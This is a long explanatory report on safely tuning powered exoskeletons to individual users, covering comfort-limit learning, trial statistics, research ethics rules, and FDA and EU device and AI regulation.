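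A change of task or footwear can invalidate the limit immediately. When the user walks faster, each stride takes less time, so a torque that builds up over a fixed percentage of the stride builds up more quickly. A shoe with a higher heel changes the angle of the foot and perhaps the timing of heel strike. A limit learned from level walking doesn't apply to stairs, where the joints move differently and a fall is more dangerous.

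The table suggests acting immediately on evidence that the limit has fallen, but waiting for new trials and a skin check before acting on a report that it has risen.

### Letting the model forget

Safe searches usually don't account for change over time, as *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024) notes. Stenger and colleagues describe two ways to deal with old data. The software can include time in the model, or it can delete old data, either all of it or all but the most recent trials.

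A simple way to include time is to multiply the covariance between two answers by

e^(−|t − t′| / T),

where t and t′ are the times of the answers and T sets how quickly they lose relevance. If T is 14 days, the factor is 0.61 after one week and 0.14 after four. Nobody has measured the right T for exoskeleton comfort, and it would differ between a person recovering from a stroke and one whose condition is stable.

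Forgetting old answers makes the system safer if its rule is cautious. The band widens as the answers age, so the higher torques drop out of the safe set and the therapist has to test them again. But forgetting is dangerous with a permissive rule like ROIAL's, because the top edge of the band rises as an old complaint fades, and the software can readmit a gait that the user once called "very bad". Complaints should therefore keep counting until a new test replaces them, even if good answers expire.

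*Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (2023) describes a method that retunes a drone when its behaviour changes. It assumes a minimum time between changes and a backup controller that can take over safely. The first assumption fits a sudden change such as a broken strap, but not a leg that swells steadily all afternoon. The backup for the hypothetical user is her starting torque of 6 N·m, or no torque if even that might hurt her.

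### What 30 trials without a complaint prove

Suppose the therapist has settled on 10 N·m, and the user then walks at that torque 30 times without complaining. If each exposure has the same chance p of a complaint and the exposures are independent, the chance of 30 good answers is (1 − p)³⁰. Setting this to 5% gives the highest complaint rate that the result leaves open at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 9.5%.

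The therapist therefore can't rule out that the user would complain about nearly one exposure in ten. A single complaint in the 30 would raise the bound to about 15%. Bringing it below 1% would require 299 exposures without a complaint, far more than anyone could reasonably ask for.

The bound is on the rate of complaints, and discomfort may be more common. If the user reports only 70% of her discomfort, a complaint rate of 9.5% corresponds to a discomfort rate of about 13.6%.

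Similar trials prove less, because they tend to succeed or fail together. If the strap happens to sit well on Tuesday, all ten of Tuesday's exposures may feel fine for that one reason. For m trials per session whose results have a correlation of ρ within the session, n trials are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Thirty trials in three sessions of ten, with a correlation of 0.3, are worth about eight, and the bound rises from 9.5% to 31%. If the results within each session were always identical, only three independent trials would remain, and the bound would be 63%. Ten more exposures on the same afternoon are therefore worth much less than a few on another day, with the strap refastened.

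Even 30 independent trials cover only the conditions in which they took place. Two-minute walks don't test an hour of wear, and good answers at 7 N·m don't count toward the 30 needed at 10 N·m.

### A procedure for checking the limit

Counting good answers can't prove that a limit is safe, so the therapist should look for different kinds of failure. The following procedure is for a user with normal sensation and has not been tested as a whole.

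1. The therapist stops the learning software and writes down the proposed limit, here 10 N·m, and the model's predicted chance of a complaint at each torque to be checked. Fixing the predictions beforehand keeps anyone from adjusting them to fit the results.
2. She tests a few held-out settings, which the model has not used, such as 7.5 and 9.5 N·m and a slightly different peak time at a low torque. All of them lie inside the accepted range. If the user dislikes settings that the model confidently predicted she would accept, the therapist should distrust the limit as well.
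3. The user repeats 6, 8 and 10 N·m in random order, without knowing which is which. The person asking the questions doesn't know either, while a second person watches the torque and can stop the device. If she complains as often at 6 as at 10 N·m, the cause is probably something other than the torque, such as the strap or a sore spot.
4. She builds up over several sessions to a walk as long as she would take in daily life, because short exposures miss chafing and fatigue.
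5. The therapist inspects the skin when the cuff comes off and again half an hour later. The user or a carer checks it the next morning and for two more days, and reports any pain.
6. The user repeats the limit on a second day, at a different time and after someone has taken the device off and refitted it. She wears the shoes she normally uses.

A stop, a "very bad" label or a lasting skin mark at the proposed limit means the limit has failed. The therapist corrects any obvious cause, lowers the limit by at least one step and repeats the check. She shouldn't average the failure with earlier good answers. Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it, because a user whose true complaint rate at 10 N·m was 12% would still complete ten repeats without a complaint 28% of the time.

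If the user can't feel the cuffs, every step uses pressure readings and skin checks instead of comfort answers. The therapist should compare the pressure readings from both days, because a higher pressure at the same torque may be the only sign that the fit has changed.

After the check, certain events should return the device to 6 N·m until the therapist has tested the limit again:

- a fall, a stumble or new pain
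- a skin mark that lasts longer than half an hour
- a new shoe, cuff, strap position or software version
- a new task, such as stairs or faster walking
- a clear change in weight, swelling, strength, sensation or medication
- several weeks without using the device
- a pressure reading well above the earlier one at the same torque

If the event suggests an injury, such as unexplained swelling in a leg without feeling, the user should take the device off and see a doctor. The manufacturer can also use these records in the monitoring it has to do after sale.

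The therapist can raise the limit only with fresh evidence at the higher torque. Months of comfortable walking at 10 N·m don't show that 11 N·m is safe. If the user's skin is healthy, she raises the torque by one step at the start of a session, then waits for the skin checks over the following days before allowing the new torque in daily use. The outer limit stays at 16 N·m however well the user has done.

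## Rules for trying settings on people

A therapist who adjusts an approved exoskeleton for one patient, within the manufacturer's instructions, is usually providing treatment. If she makes the same adjustment to test a new tuning algorithm, she is doing research, and an ethics committee has to approve the study before anyone puts the device on. Committees normally expect a description of what each participant will go through, which is difficult to provide when each setting depends on the user's earlier answers. The three Atalante users each walked with 40 of 1,750 possible gaits, and nobody could have listed those 40 in advance.

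### Which rules apply

The 2024 version of the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's ethical code for medical research, requires researchers to monitor risks throughout a study and to get an ethics committee's approval before changing the protocol. Under ISO 14155, the international standard for clinical studies of devices, the sponsor (whoever initiates the study and answers for it) should also define acceptable levels of risk beforehand and respond if the study exceeds them. Neither document is a law, but regulators and journals widely expect researchers to follow them.

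In the United States, an ethics committee called an institutional review board (IRB) checks that a study keeps risks as low as a sound design allows and that the benefits justify them. Device studies also fall under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigational Device Exemptions* (1980), known as Part 812, which applies even to research on a single person if it aims to determine whether a device is safe or effective.

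Under Part 812, the sponsor needs approval from both the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the IRB if the device poses a significant risk, meaning "a potential for serious risk to the health, safety, or welfare of a subject". Otherwise, IRB approval is normally enough. The sponsor explains to the IRB why it thinks the device does not pose a significant risk, and the IRB can disagree. The FDA's *Significant Risk and Nonsignificant Risk Medical Device Studies* (2006) gives examples of both kinds of device.

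Whether an exoskeleton poses a significant risk probably depends on who wears it. A sponsor could reasonably argue that a hip exoskeleton capped at 8 N·m poses no significant risk to healthy students. That would be much harder to argue for a device that carries people with fragile bones through whole steps. The hypothetical user is a borderline case, since she can stand on her own but a mistimed push could make her fall.

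Part 812 exempts consumer preference testing only if the testing puts nobody at risk and isn't meant to determine safety or effectiveness. A search for a personal safety limit would almost certainly fail both conditions, even if the team tunes the settings by user preference.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) sets the conditions for studies that manufacturers use to get a device approved. Such a study must involve "as little pain, discomfort, fear and any other foreseeable risk as possible". The study plan must define a risk threshold and a degree of distress, and the team must constantly monitor both. In a tuning study, a "very bad" label could define the degree of distress. The risk threshold should be a measured load or joint angle, because some users can't feel when they are in danger.

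Studies with other purposes have to meet a shorter list of conditions that omits the one on discomfort. These studies include basic research and feasibility studies, according to the Johner Institute's *Clinical investigations of medical devices*. A university laboratory testing a new algorithm may therefore be exempt from the strictest European rule on discomfort, unless national law or the ethics committee imposes something similar. Teams should check the current text, since the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would amend the regulation.

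### What the committee approves

None of these rules was written for software that chooses settings as it learns. But Part 812 requires the plan to describe "each anticipated change in the device", and a sponsor can reasonably treat every setting within a stated range as an anticipated change. The committee then approves the range, the starting point, the rule for changing the setting and the rule for stopping.

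| Part of the procedure | What the protocol should state | Example for the hypothetical user |
|---|---|---|
| Range | Limits for every parameter and for the rate of change, with the evidence for them | Peak torque up to 16 N·m, changing by at most 80 N·m per second; peak time within 5% of a stride of the starting value |
| Starting point | The first setting, why it suits this person and how the device reaches it | 6 N·m, reached gradually from zero, first standing and then walking slowly |
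| Rule for moving | The largest step, the answers that permit it, the software version and its fixed values, and the number and length of exposures | Up 1 N·m after "fine"; the model can reject a step but not enlarge it; at most ten two-minute exposures per session |
| Rule for stopping | What ends an exposure, a session, one person's participation and the whole study, and who decides | Any request to stop brings the torque to zero; a stumble or new pain ends the session; a serious injury pauses the study |

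Lakmazaheri and colleagues published an unusually complete protocol, but a committee could still have questioned the range of settings it allowed. They limited the timing of peak torque to between 45 and 55% of a stride for safety, yet one torque curve in the first session peaked at 40%. Their evidence for that range came from healthy adults aged 22 to 37, but their participants were over 65. They also used the same 60 N·m ceiling for everyone, which is 0.55 N·m per kilogram for the heaviest participant (110 kg) and 1.13 for the lightest (53 kg). The personal limits from the first session gave some protection, but the software could raise them. A ceiling per kilogram would have been fairer to the lighter participants.

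A committee can also set part of the range itself, as the ethics board did when it capped the force in Yandell's pulling experiment.

Few committee members can judge an algorithm from its code, so the committee should ask the team to run it on thousands of simulated users before trying it on people. Some simulated users should under-report discomfort, and some should have a limit that drops suddenly when a strap slips. The team should report how often and how far the software exceeds the limit, both on average and for the worst-affected group. In simulation, for example, SafeOpt had a low average failure rate but a much higher rate for the worst curve.

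Once the study starts, the software can move from 9 to 10 N·m under the approved rule without further permission. *Supplemental applications*, a section of Part 812 of the Code of Federal Regulations, generally requires the sponsor of an FDA-approved study to get approval before changing the rule in a way that affects participants' safety. Such changes would include a higher torque cap, larger steps or a less cautious model. Certain smaller changes require only a notice within five working days. In studies under the full European rules, the sponsor must notify the authorities of a substantial change and wait at least 38 days before making it.

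Software that learns from one participant and applies the results to the next needs particular care. The committee's approval covers this software if the plan explains how it works, but adding it halfway through because tuning is too slow changes the plan.

### Screening and protection from falls

Lakmazaheri's exclusion of people with orthopaedic or cardiovascular conditions may be enough for active older adults. A study of people with paralysis or weak bones needs more specific checks:

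- **Bone density.** The team scans the hips and knees, and X-rays the feet of anyone who has not walked for a long time. The protocol has to state a cut-off and justify it.
- **Skin.** An open sore or lasting redness where the device presses rules a person out until it heals. Staff check again before and after every session.
- **Range of motion.** A therapist measures each joint and enters the results as that person's limits. If the planned movement needs more range than the person has, they can't take part.
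- **Blood pressure.** Staff measure it lying down and again within three minutes of standing. A drop of 20 mmHg or more in the upper reading is the usual sign of instability. People with a spinal injury in the upper back or neck also need a record of their normal pressure, because a reading that looks ordinary can be dangerously high for them.

Strict screening makes a study safer but less informative about the people who will eventually use the device. Li and colleagues acknowledge that firm conclusions about gait preferences require trials with people whose legs are completely paralyzed. A sensible order is to test non-disabled people first, then patients with normal sensation, and only then those who can't feel their legs. Results from one group can reveal software faults, but they don't establish limits for the next group.

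During tuning, an overhead harness should stop a fall before the user's knees reach the floor. At least one trained spotter should hold a stop button and do nothing except watch the user. The spotter has to know when the torque is about to change, even if the person asking the questions doesn't. Staff should first practise catching and lowering a non-disabled wearer, as VariLeg's team did. They should record every time the harness takes the user's weight, because otherwise a setting that makes people fall could look harmless.

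### When to stop and what to report

The team should pause the study the same day if the device may have caused even one serious injury. For discomfort, it can set a stopping threshold in advance. Suppose the team expects one setting in 20 to feel "very bad" and plans 30 trials per person. It could stop tuning for anyone who gives that label five times. If the trials are independent, this rule will stop only 1.6% of participants if the expected rate is right, and about 75% if the true rate is one in five.

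Under Part 812, an investigator has ten working days to report an unanticipated serious effect of the device to the sponsor and the IRB. If the sponsor decides the effect poses an unreasonable risk, it must end the affected parts of the study within five working days of that decision and within 15 working days of first learning of the effect. An effect listed in the plan still counts as unanticipated if it is more severe or more frequent than the plan states. The plan should therefore give an expected rate for each effect it lists, so that the team can tell whether, for example, a second fracture was anticipated.

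The full European rules also require the sponsor to report near misses, which are device faults that might have led to a serious event if circumstances had been "less fortunate". If a software error sends the torque to 15 N·m and only the harness prevents a bad fall, the sponsor must report it even though nobody was hurt. A sponsor that halts a study for safety reasons must tell all the member states involved within 24 hours.

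Part 812 requires a record of the date and time of each participant's use of the device. A tuning study should also record each setting, the user's answer, the model's prediction and the software version. Without these records, nobody could work out why the software chose the torque that came before an injury. Staff should contact participants over the few days after testing to ask about delayed injuries.

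### Consent when discomfort is part of the procedure

Consent forms usually list discomfort among the possible risks. In a search that raises the torque until the user complains, discomfort is how the search ends, so the form should say to expect it. The hypothetical user also needs to know that:

- software will choose the settings, and people have reviewed the range but not every combination
- some settings will be repeats
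- soreness or skin damage may appear days later
- the study may not find a setting that helps her, and the limit it finds may be wrong
- the team may keep using her answers after she leaves

Under the European Union's regulation, withdrawing consent doesn't affect the use of data already collected. After a participant withdraws, her answers could therefore continue to influence the settings that later participants receive.

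Researchers call these methods "safe Bayesian optimization", but Part 812 prohibits a sponsor from representing an investigational device as safe for the purpose under study. A leaflet that promised a "safe algorithm" would also mislead participants, who are likely to think it can't hurt them.

Participants have a legal right to withdraw at any time without giving a reason, but someone strapped into a walking exoskeleton can't leave immediately. The protocol should state how quickly the device reaches a safe position and how long it takes to get the person out, and staff should demonstrate both before the first trial. Participants should also be able to refuse a single setting without leaving the study, as participants in Lakmazaheri's study could.

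The social pressures that lead users to under-report discomfort can also keep them in a study they want to leave. The Declaration of Helsinki recommends that someone independent seek consent when a participant depends on the researcher for care. The team can also pay participants for each session they start, instead of offering a bonus for finishing, and state in writing that stopping won't affect their treatment.

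Legal protections for people who can't consent do not cover everyone who can't detect harm. A man with complete paralysis of the legs can understand the study and agree to it, but he can't tell the team that he has just broken his heel. The protocol should therefore name someone to check his skin and the measured loads, and let that person end a session even if he wants to continue.

For adults who lack the capacity to consent, the European rules require a representative's agreement, a direct benefit that outweighs the risks, and evidence that the study can't get comparable data from people who can consent. An early test of a tuning algorithm would almost certainly fail that last requirement. If such a person takes part in a later study, staff should treat pulling away or crying out as a request to stop. People with aphasia often understand more than they can say, so the team should offer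 pictures and extra time before concluding that they can't consent.

### How many bad settings are acceptable

Designers disagree about whether a tuning algorithm may sometimes choose a bad setting. Li and colleagues argue that methods built to avoid every unsafe setting are too conservative for their exoskeleton, because an occasional bad gait is tolerable. A search that permits some bad settings explores more of the options in 30 trials, whereas a slower search tires users and keeps them strapped in for longer.

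Those who want no bad settings can argue that the participant bears the harm while other people may get most of the benefit. Also, software that hasn't yet found the limit can't predict whether the next bad setting will be unpleasant or dangerous. Li's "very bad" label covered both, so it doesn't show which kind a participant experienced. However, even a cautious search can't guarantee that participants will never experience a bad setting.

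Accepting some bad settings is easiest to justify when they cause only brief discomfort. An adult who can feel the discomfort and stop it can reasonably agree to it, as people do when they exercise hard or give blood. The team should still cause no more discomfort than it needs to. A stricter rule worked about as well in Li's simulations, so the looser one would be hard to defend where the law requires as little discomfort as possible.

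Fear deserves more caution because it can outlast the trial. One of Li's three participants had never used the exoskeleton but still began with a random gait. Starting with a comfortable gait would have used one of the 30 trials, which seems worthwhile to avoid frightening a beginner.

A user may label a harmful setting "good" before skin or muscle damage appears, so faster learning mostly fails to justify risking such damage. The team should use pressure limits and skin checks to prevent harmful exposures, and should never create them to gather information.

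No gain in speed justifies deliberately risking a fall, a fracture or a dangerous rise in blood pressure. Participants can consent to the risk that remains after screening and fixed limits, but an algorithm shouldn't have to cause one of these harms to learn that a setting is dangerous. This rules out a permissive search based on comfort labels for people who can't feel their legs.

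## Rules for devices that adjust themselves to the user

When researchers test a self-adjusting device on a small group of people they watch closely, an ethics committee approves the range of settings and the rule for choosing among them. To sell the device, the maker has to convince a regulator that the range and the rule are safe for users the maker will never meet. American and European rules cover software, motors and instructions in detail, but they don't prescribe how to find out what an individual user tolerates.

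### What the FDA requires of exoskeletons

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Class I devices must meet general requirements such as honest labelling. Class II devices must also meet "special controls" for their type, and class III devices usually need full premarket approval. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Physical Medicine Devices; Classification of the Powered Exoskeleton* (2015) put powered exoskeletons in class II, following a request from the maker of ReWalk. Anyone who wants to sell a similar device must first send the FDA a premarket notification, known as a 510(k), to show that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. Patients need a prescription for a powered exoskeleton.

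The 2015 version of section 890.3480 of the federal device regulations covered exoskeletons that enable people to walk. The current text, which FindLaw reproduces, covers any powered brace for paralyzed or weakened legs that has a medical purpose. The FDA notes that such a device may move just one joint. The current rule would therefore cover a hip exoskeleton for the hypothetical user, who can already walk.

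The special controls require makers to analyse the software's hazards, test the device's safeguards under worst-case conditions and run clinical tests in places like those where people will use it. Makers must also train clinicians, users and companions, and explain how to fit and program the device. The rule sets no maximum torque, pressure or speed.

The FDA's 2015 order is weakest on skin injuries. It lists 12 measures against falls, including software checks and durability tests, but only three against bruises, abrasions and pressure sores: clinical testing, training and labelling. A clinical trial shows how often sores occur at the settings its participants used. If the software later picks stronger settings for other people, the trial provides little evidence about their risk of sores. The maker of a self-tuning device should therefore also measure strap pressure at the strongest settings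 the software can reach.

### Lighter rules for prostheses

Prosthetic knees, ankles and sockets are class I components under federal regulations (eCFR, *External limb prosthetic component*). Their makers don't have to submit a 510(k) and are exempt from most of the FDA's manufacturing-quality rules, but they must still keep records and complaint files. Preassembled leg prostheses are class II but also exempt from the 510(k) (CustomsMobile, *External assembled lower limb prosthesis*). The federal device database lists Össur's motorized knee in the preassembled category (AccessGUDID, *Power Knee*). Powered arms that move several joints at once have a separate entry in the FDA's *Product Classification* database.

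A prosthetic knee that tunes itself could therefore reach patients without FDA review, unless it loses its exemption. Under section 890.9, which the legal database Lexaris reproduces in part, a device can lose its exemption if the maker intends it for lay use and only professionals used such devices before. Prosthetists currently adjust the Power Knee's clinical settings, so software that let users adjust them at home might well require a 510(k) submission.

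The rules are less clear for software that a prosthetist runs in the clinic. A device also loses its exemption if it uses a "different fundamental scientific technology", and the regulation gives the example of cutting tissue with a laser instead of a blade. A learning algorithm that controls the same motor probably doesn't count as a different technology.

This division does not closely match the level of risk. A powered knee that bends at the wrong moment can make its user fall, but the hypothetical hip exoskeleton user can stand on her own legs if the motors fail.

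### When tuning counts as ordinary use

Many cleared exoskeletons have adjustable settings. The therapist configures the Indego through a wireless app and adjusts it during training, and EksoNR has a hand-held control for specifying settings, according to clearance documents posted by the consultancy Innolitics. A therapist who changes these settings as the instructions allow isn't changing the device's design, so nobody has to notify the FDA.

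A maker needs a new 510(k) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or for a major change in intended use. Adding automatic tuning to a cleared exoskeleton would probably require one even if the permitted torques stayed the same, because the software would replace a decision made by the therapist. The FDA would need evidence about the software as well as the torques.

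Once the FDA has cleared the tuning software, the limit it learns for one user is best understood as a result of using the device, because the rule for updating the model of her comfort stays the same even though the model changes with every answer. This argument holds only if the maker tested the rule across all the settings it can reach, including with users who give misleading answers. The table applies this reasoning to the hypothetical user's exoskeleton, assuming that the FDA has cleared its tuning software with an outer limit of 16 N·m.

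| Change | Probable treatment in the United States |
|---|---|
| The therapist raises her torque from 9 to 10 N·m, as the instructions allow | Ordinary use |
| The software updates the model of her comfort and rejects 11 N·m | Ordinary use |
| The maker replaces the starting assumptions for all new users, using 100 clinic records | A design change, which may need a new 510(k) |
| The maker raises the outer limit to 18 N·m | New 510(k) |
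| The maker offers tuning at home without a therapist | New 510(k), because the intended use changes |

The third case is the easiest to overlook. The torque range stays the same, but the new assumptions could cause the software to treat an unusual user's complaint as noise, as in the earlier example with clinic records. Even if a maker decides it doesn't need a new 510(k), it still has to review, approve and document the design change, as the FDA reminds companies in its clearance letters.

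### Approving future changes in advance

A predetermined change control plan lets a device maker get FDA authorization for certain changes in advance, then make them without another submission. The plan describes the changes, how the maker will test and release them, and their benefits and risks. The changes generally cannot alter the device's intended use. Congress gave the FDA the power to authorize these plans in 2022, and the agency issued guidance for devices that use AI in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

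The guidance distinguishes global changes, which go to every device, from local ones, which differ between sites or patients. Replacing the starting assumptions for all new users would be global. A local change might let each clinic's software adapt its questions to that clinic's patients. A plan may be unnecessary if the learning changes only a stored personal limit, in the way the FDA originally reviewed. The boundary isn't sharp, and an unsure maker can ask the FDA before submitting.

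For the hypothetical hip exoskeleton, a plan might allow the maker to update the starting assumptions once a year but never to change the 16 N·m cap or the response to a complaint. Before each release, the maker would test the new version on records from users whose data it had not used to build the assumptions. The maker would not release the new version if it proposed a torque above a known limit more often than the old one, either across all users or within any group.

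A separate FDA guidance from September 2023 covers physiologic closed-loop control, in which a device measures something about the patient's body and automatically adjusts treatment to control it. Under the guidance, manufacturers should address what the device will do if a sensor fails, how it hands control back to a person and how well it works for patients who respond differently. An exoskeleton that lowered its torque to keep the user's heart rate below a limit would fit this description fairly well. One that learns from comfort ratings fits less well, because a rating isn't a physiological measurement. The advice about failures is still useful for both, although FDA guidance isn't legally binding.

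### Eve, a cleared device fitted to each person

Eve is a personal exoskeleton from Wandercraft, which also makes Atalante. It has 12 motors and balances without crutches. According to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) database, the agency received the submission on 5 February 2026 and cleared the device on 3 August. The entry lists three clinical trials and no authorized change control plan. At the end of August, the FDA had not yet linked a summary of the evidence to the entry, so the public details come mainly from Wandercraft.

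According to Wandercraft's *A new way to move*, Eve is for adults with a spinal cord injury at any level who can operate its controller and tolerate standing. By comparison, the FDA's original authorization of ReWalk (Innolitics, *DEN130034*) allowed people with injuries from the seventh thoracic vertebra down to use the device with a companion, but limited people with slightly higher injuries to using it in rehabilitation centres.

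Many people with a qualifying injury can't use Eve, according to Exoskeleton Report's *FDA Clearance for Eve, Wandercraft’s Personal Use Self-Balancing Walking Exoskeleton* (2026). Users must weigh no more than 100 kg, be no taller than 1.94 m, and have leg lengths, pelvis width and joint mobility within set ranges. They can walk only on level, firm, dry and smooth surfaces, indoors or in places such as a patio. Wandercraft rules out stairs, slopes, crowded areas and parking lots, and warns users never to cross a public street because Eve is too slow.

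A trained companion has to stay within arm's reach. The companion takes a physical test of whether they can hold the device if the user loses balance. User and companion train together for five sessions of about two hours each, which can take as little as a week. They then take an assessment that includes emergencies. A week leaves little time to check for skin damage, since deep pressure damage can take two or three days to appear.

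Wandercraft customizes Eve's hardware and software to each user, but it doesn't disclose which software settings it changes or how it chooses them. A device fitted to each user can therefore be cleared, but Eve's clearance is not evidence that the FDA has accepted a method for learning limits from comfort ratings. Without an authorized change plan, Wandercraft must also assess each later change to Eve's design under the ordinary rules.

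#### What the trials can establish

One of the trials in the FDA's entry planned to enroll 24 people with spinal cord injuries at or above the sixth thoracic vertebra and had 26 exclusion criteria, according to ClinicalTrialsFinder's *Self-balancing Personal Exoskeleton for SCI*. Biotech Hunter's *Self-balancing Personal Exoskeleton for SCI* reports that participants practised in mock kitchens, bathrooms and elevators. People with injuries this high tend to have less trunk control, so the trial was a demanding test of balance. Even if all 24 finished without a serious injury, the true rate of serious injury could be as high as about 12% at 95% confidence.

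Another trial had adverse events as its main outcome, according to the trial listing site Syfrah. In its clearance announcement, Wandercraft (2026) reports that participants at three sites met the main targets for walking and usability, and that some reported better sleep or bladder function. The announcement does not give the number of adverse events.

An earlier usability study shows why individual results matter. Wandercraft (2025) reported a median success rate of 100% across 16 critical tasks, but only 80% for getting the user out in an emergency. A median can be 100% despite several failures, and emergency extraction is the task where a companion's mistake matters most. Veeva's *Human Factors Validation Testing of the Wandercraft Personal Exoskeleton* lists a planned enrollment of up to 14 people, including both users and companions. Reviewers would need to know what went wrong in the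 failed extractions and whether Wandercraft changed the training or the device.

#### Evidence from the clinic version

Much more is public about Atalante X, Wandercraft's device for rehabilitation centres. In October 2025, the FDA (2025) extended the device's clearance to people with higher spinal cord injuries and people with multiple sclerosis. The technology had barely changed, but Wandercraft still had to submit a new 510(k) with clinical evidence. A maker that wants to extend self-tuning from users with normal sensation to those without it should expect to submit a new 510(k) with clinical evidence too.

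The new evidence came from 33 people with spinal cord injuries and 18 with multiple sclerosis. They reported tiredness or dizziness, muscle and shoulder pain, and minor skin problems, but no serious adverse events. With only 51 people, the true rate of serious events could still be as high as about 5.7%, which is above the fracture rates reported for other exoskeletons. The study therefore can't show that fractures are rarer with Atalante X than with those devices.

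Wandercraft also submitted data on more than 978 patients who had completed at least three sessions. This much larger group leaves out anyone who stopped after one or two sessions, which is when some exoskeleton users in earlier reports broke bones. The maker of a self-tuning device should count everyone from their first use, including people who never came back.

### Europe's device and AI rules

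A medical exoskeleton sold in the European Union must meet the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021. Some devices certified under the older rules can stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their class, if they meet certain conditions. The regulation requires a device that supplies energy to a patient to let the amount be set and maintained accurately enough for safety, but it doesn't specify an amount for leg exoskeletons.

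Powered exoskeletons will usually fall into class IIa, or class IIb if they deliver energy in a potentially hazardous way. Both classes require an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that governments authorise to check products. A stricter rule puts treatment devices in class III if a built-in diagnostic function largely determines how the device manages the patient. Measuring joint angles to time a push probably doesn't count as diagnosis. An exoskeleton that detected a dangerous rise in blood pressure and changed the treatment in response would be more likely to fall into class III.

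The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI. If a medical device needs a notified body's assessment, an AI system is high-risk when it is the device itself or a safety component of it. Software that learns a user's comfort with a Gaussian process would probably count as AI, but a fixed rule that raises the torque by 1 N·m after each "fine" probably would not. The simpler method could therefore spare the maker these duties and be just as safe.

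These duties were due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but amendments in 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028. The amendments set an earlier date, 2 December 2027, for stand-alone systems in sensitive areas such as hiring. AI systems already on the market when the duties begin will generally be subject to them only if their design later changes significantly. The European Commission's 2025 proposal to amend the device regulation would stop most of these duties from applying directly to medical devices, so makers should check whether it has become law.

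Makers of high-risk systems have to manage risks throughout the product's life, use suitable data, keep logs and let people oversee the system. If the system keeps learning after sale, the maker must also guard against feedback loops, in which biased outputs distort the data for later decisions. A tuning system could create such a loop by avoiding high torques after a few early users complain, because it then never collects the answers that would show whether others tolerate them. If it uses only answers from people who kept wearing the device, it will overestimate how much torque users tolerate.

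Under the EU's AI Act, changes that the maker planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as a "substantial modification", so they don't require a new assessment under that act. But the EU's medical device regulation still applies, and the notified body may have to approve a change that affects safety. FDA authorization of a change plan doesn't replace assessment or approval under either law.

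### What the standards specify

Makers can use international standards to show regulators that they have met a requirement. Following the standards is usually voluntary, but a maker that doesn't must show in another way that it meets the requirement. ISO 14971 covers risk management, and IEC 62366-1 covers usability. IEC 60601-1 applies to electrical medical equipment in general, and IEC 60601-1-10 applies to devices that automatically control a physiological variable. IEC 80601-2-78 covers medical rehabilitation robots. ISO 22523 covers artificial limbs and braces worn outside the body, and ISO 13482 covers non-medical personal care robots, including wearable ones.

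| Standard | Number, test or process? | What it leaves to the maker |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971 | Process | How much risk is acceptable |
| IEC 60601-1 | Numbers and tests, such as a 43 °C limit for parts that touch the patient for ten minutes or more | How hard a strap may press on a particular user |
| IEC 60601-1-10 | Mainly a process, including how to check the controller's response | The right target and safe range for a patient |
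| IEC 80601-2-78 | Process and tests for hazards such as unintended movement | Personal limits on force and movement |
| IEC 62366-1 | Process, ending in tests with users | Which results are good enough |
| ISO 13482 | Mostly a process, with some tests | Most limits on force for a particular wearer |
| ISO 22523 | Tests, especially of strength | What a person tolerates in the socket |

None of these standards prescribes how to learn a personal limit. IEC 60601-1-10 covers the most similar control problem, but it assumes that the device controls something measurable, such as blood pressure. The machines in IEC 80601-2-78 are the most similar, though they don't include prostheses, and a maker can follow that standard without asking users about comfort during tuning.

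Leaving the numbers open is partly sensible, because a single torque limit for everyone would be either too low to help many people or too high for someone with fragile bones. But a standard could require minimum tests of the learning method, such as repeating an accepted setting on another day or simulating users who don't report pain. Such tests would make devices easier to compare.

ISO has been revising the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 to cover service robots more generally. Before testing, a maker should check which edition is current and whether the regulator accepts it, because a revision doesn't automatically change the law.

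### Exoskeletons sold without medical claims

A company can sell a hip exoskeleton to hikers as a way to climb with less effort, without a prescription or a therapist. Consumer exoskeletons alone are becoming hard to keep track of, according to the August 2026 *Exoskeleton Report* newsletter. The FDA's *TPLC* database lists a cleared medical exoskeleton from Samsung, which is better known for consumer electronics, so the same kind of company can make either consumer or medical exoskeletons.

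Whether medical device rules apply depends mainly on what the maker intends the product to do. An exoskeleton advertised for walking after a stroke is a medical device. In the United States, leaving out the word "medical" doesn't always avoid the rules, because the legal definition includes some products intended to affect how the body functions. The FDA doesn't enforce its device rules for low-risk wellness products, but a strong powered exoskeleton could pose more risk than that policy allows.

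Consumer products still have to be safe. American companies must report a potentially dangerous defect to the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning about it. In Europe, general product safety law applies, and a powered exoskeleton also counts as machinery. A new Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires that machines with self-evolving behaviour not act beyond their defined task and movement space. This is close to an outer limit that learning can't change, though the regulation doesn't specify how much force a wearer can tolerate.

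Standards for consumer devices don't fill this gap. According to the same newsletter, Viking Exos is using two ASTM standards, F3358 and F3427, to test and document its battery-free back support. F3358 covers labels and user information, and F3427 covers how to record test conditions, so a product could follow both and still dig into the user's thigh.

The hypothetical user could buy a consumer exoskeleton without going through a therapist. It might suit her, because she can feel discomfort and take the device off. But a person with diabetes who has lost some feeling without noticing could also buy one, and no one would check their skin. A maker that adds automatic tuning to a consumer device should therefore assume that some wearers can't feel harm, keep the fixed cap low, and tell people with reduced sensation not to use the device.

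### Duties after the sale

Medical device makers must investigate complaints and report serious injuries. In the United States, they usually have 30 days to report a death or serious injury that the device may have caused, or a malfunction that could cause one if it happened again. In Europe, they have 15 days for most serious incidents and less for deaths and serious threats to public health. A "very bad" comfort label wouldn't normally require a report, but a pressure sore that needed surgery would.

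The FDA's database lists only 17 reports about powered exoskeletons from 2021 to 2025. Bone fracture is listed six times, limb fracture twice and hip fracture once, though one report can have more than one of these labels. Only one report mentions incorrect control or treatment settings, and seven identify no device or use problem. The FDA's page for preassembled leg prostheses lists nine reports from 2021 to 2026. These counts are too incomplete to help a maker work out whether its tuning software was choosing harmful settings.

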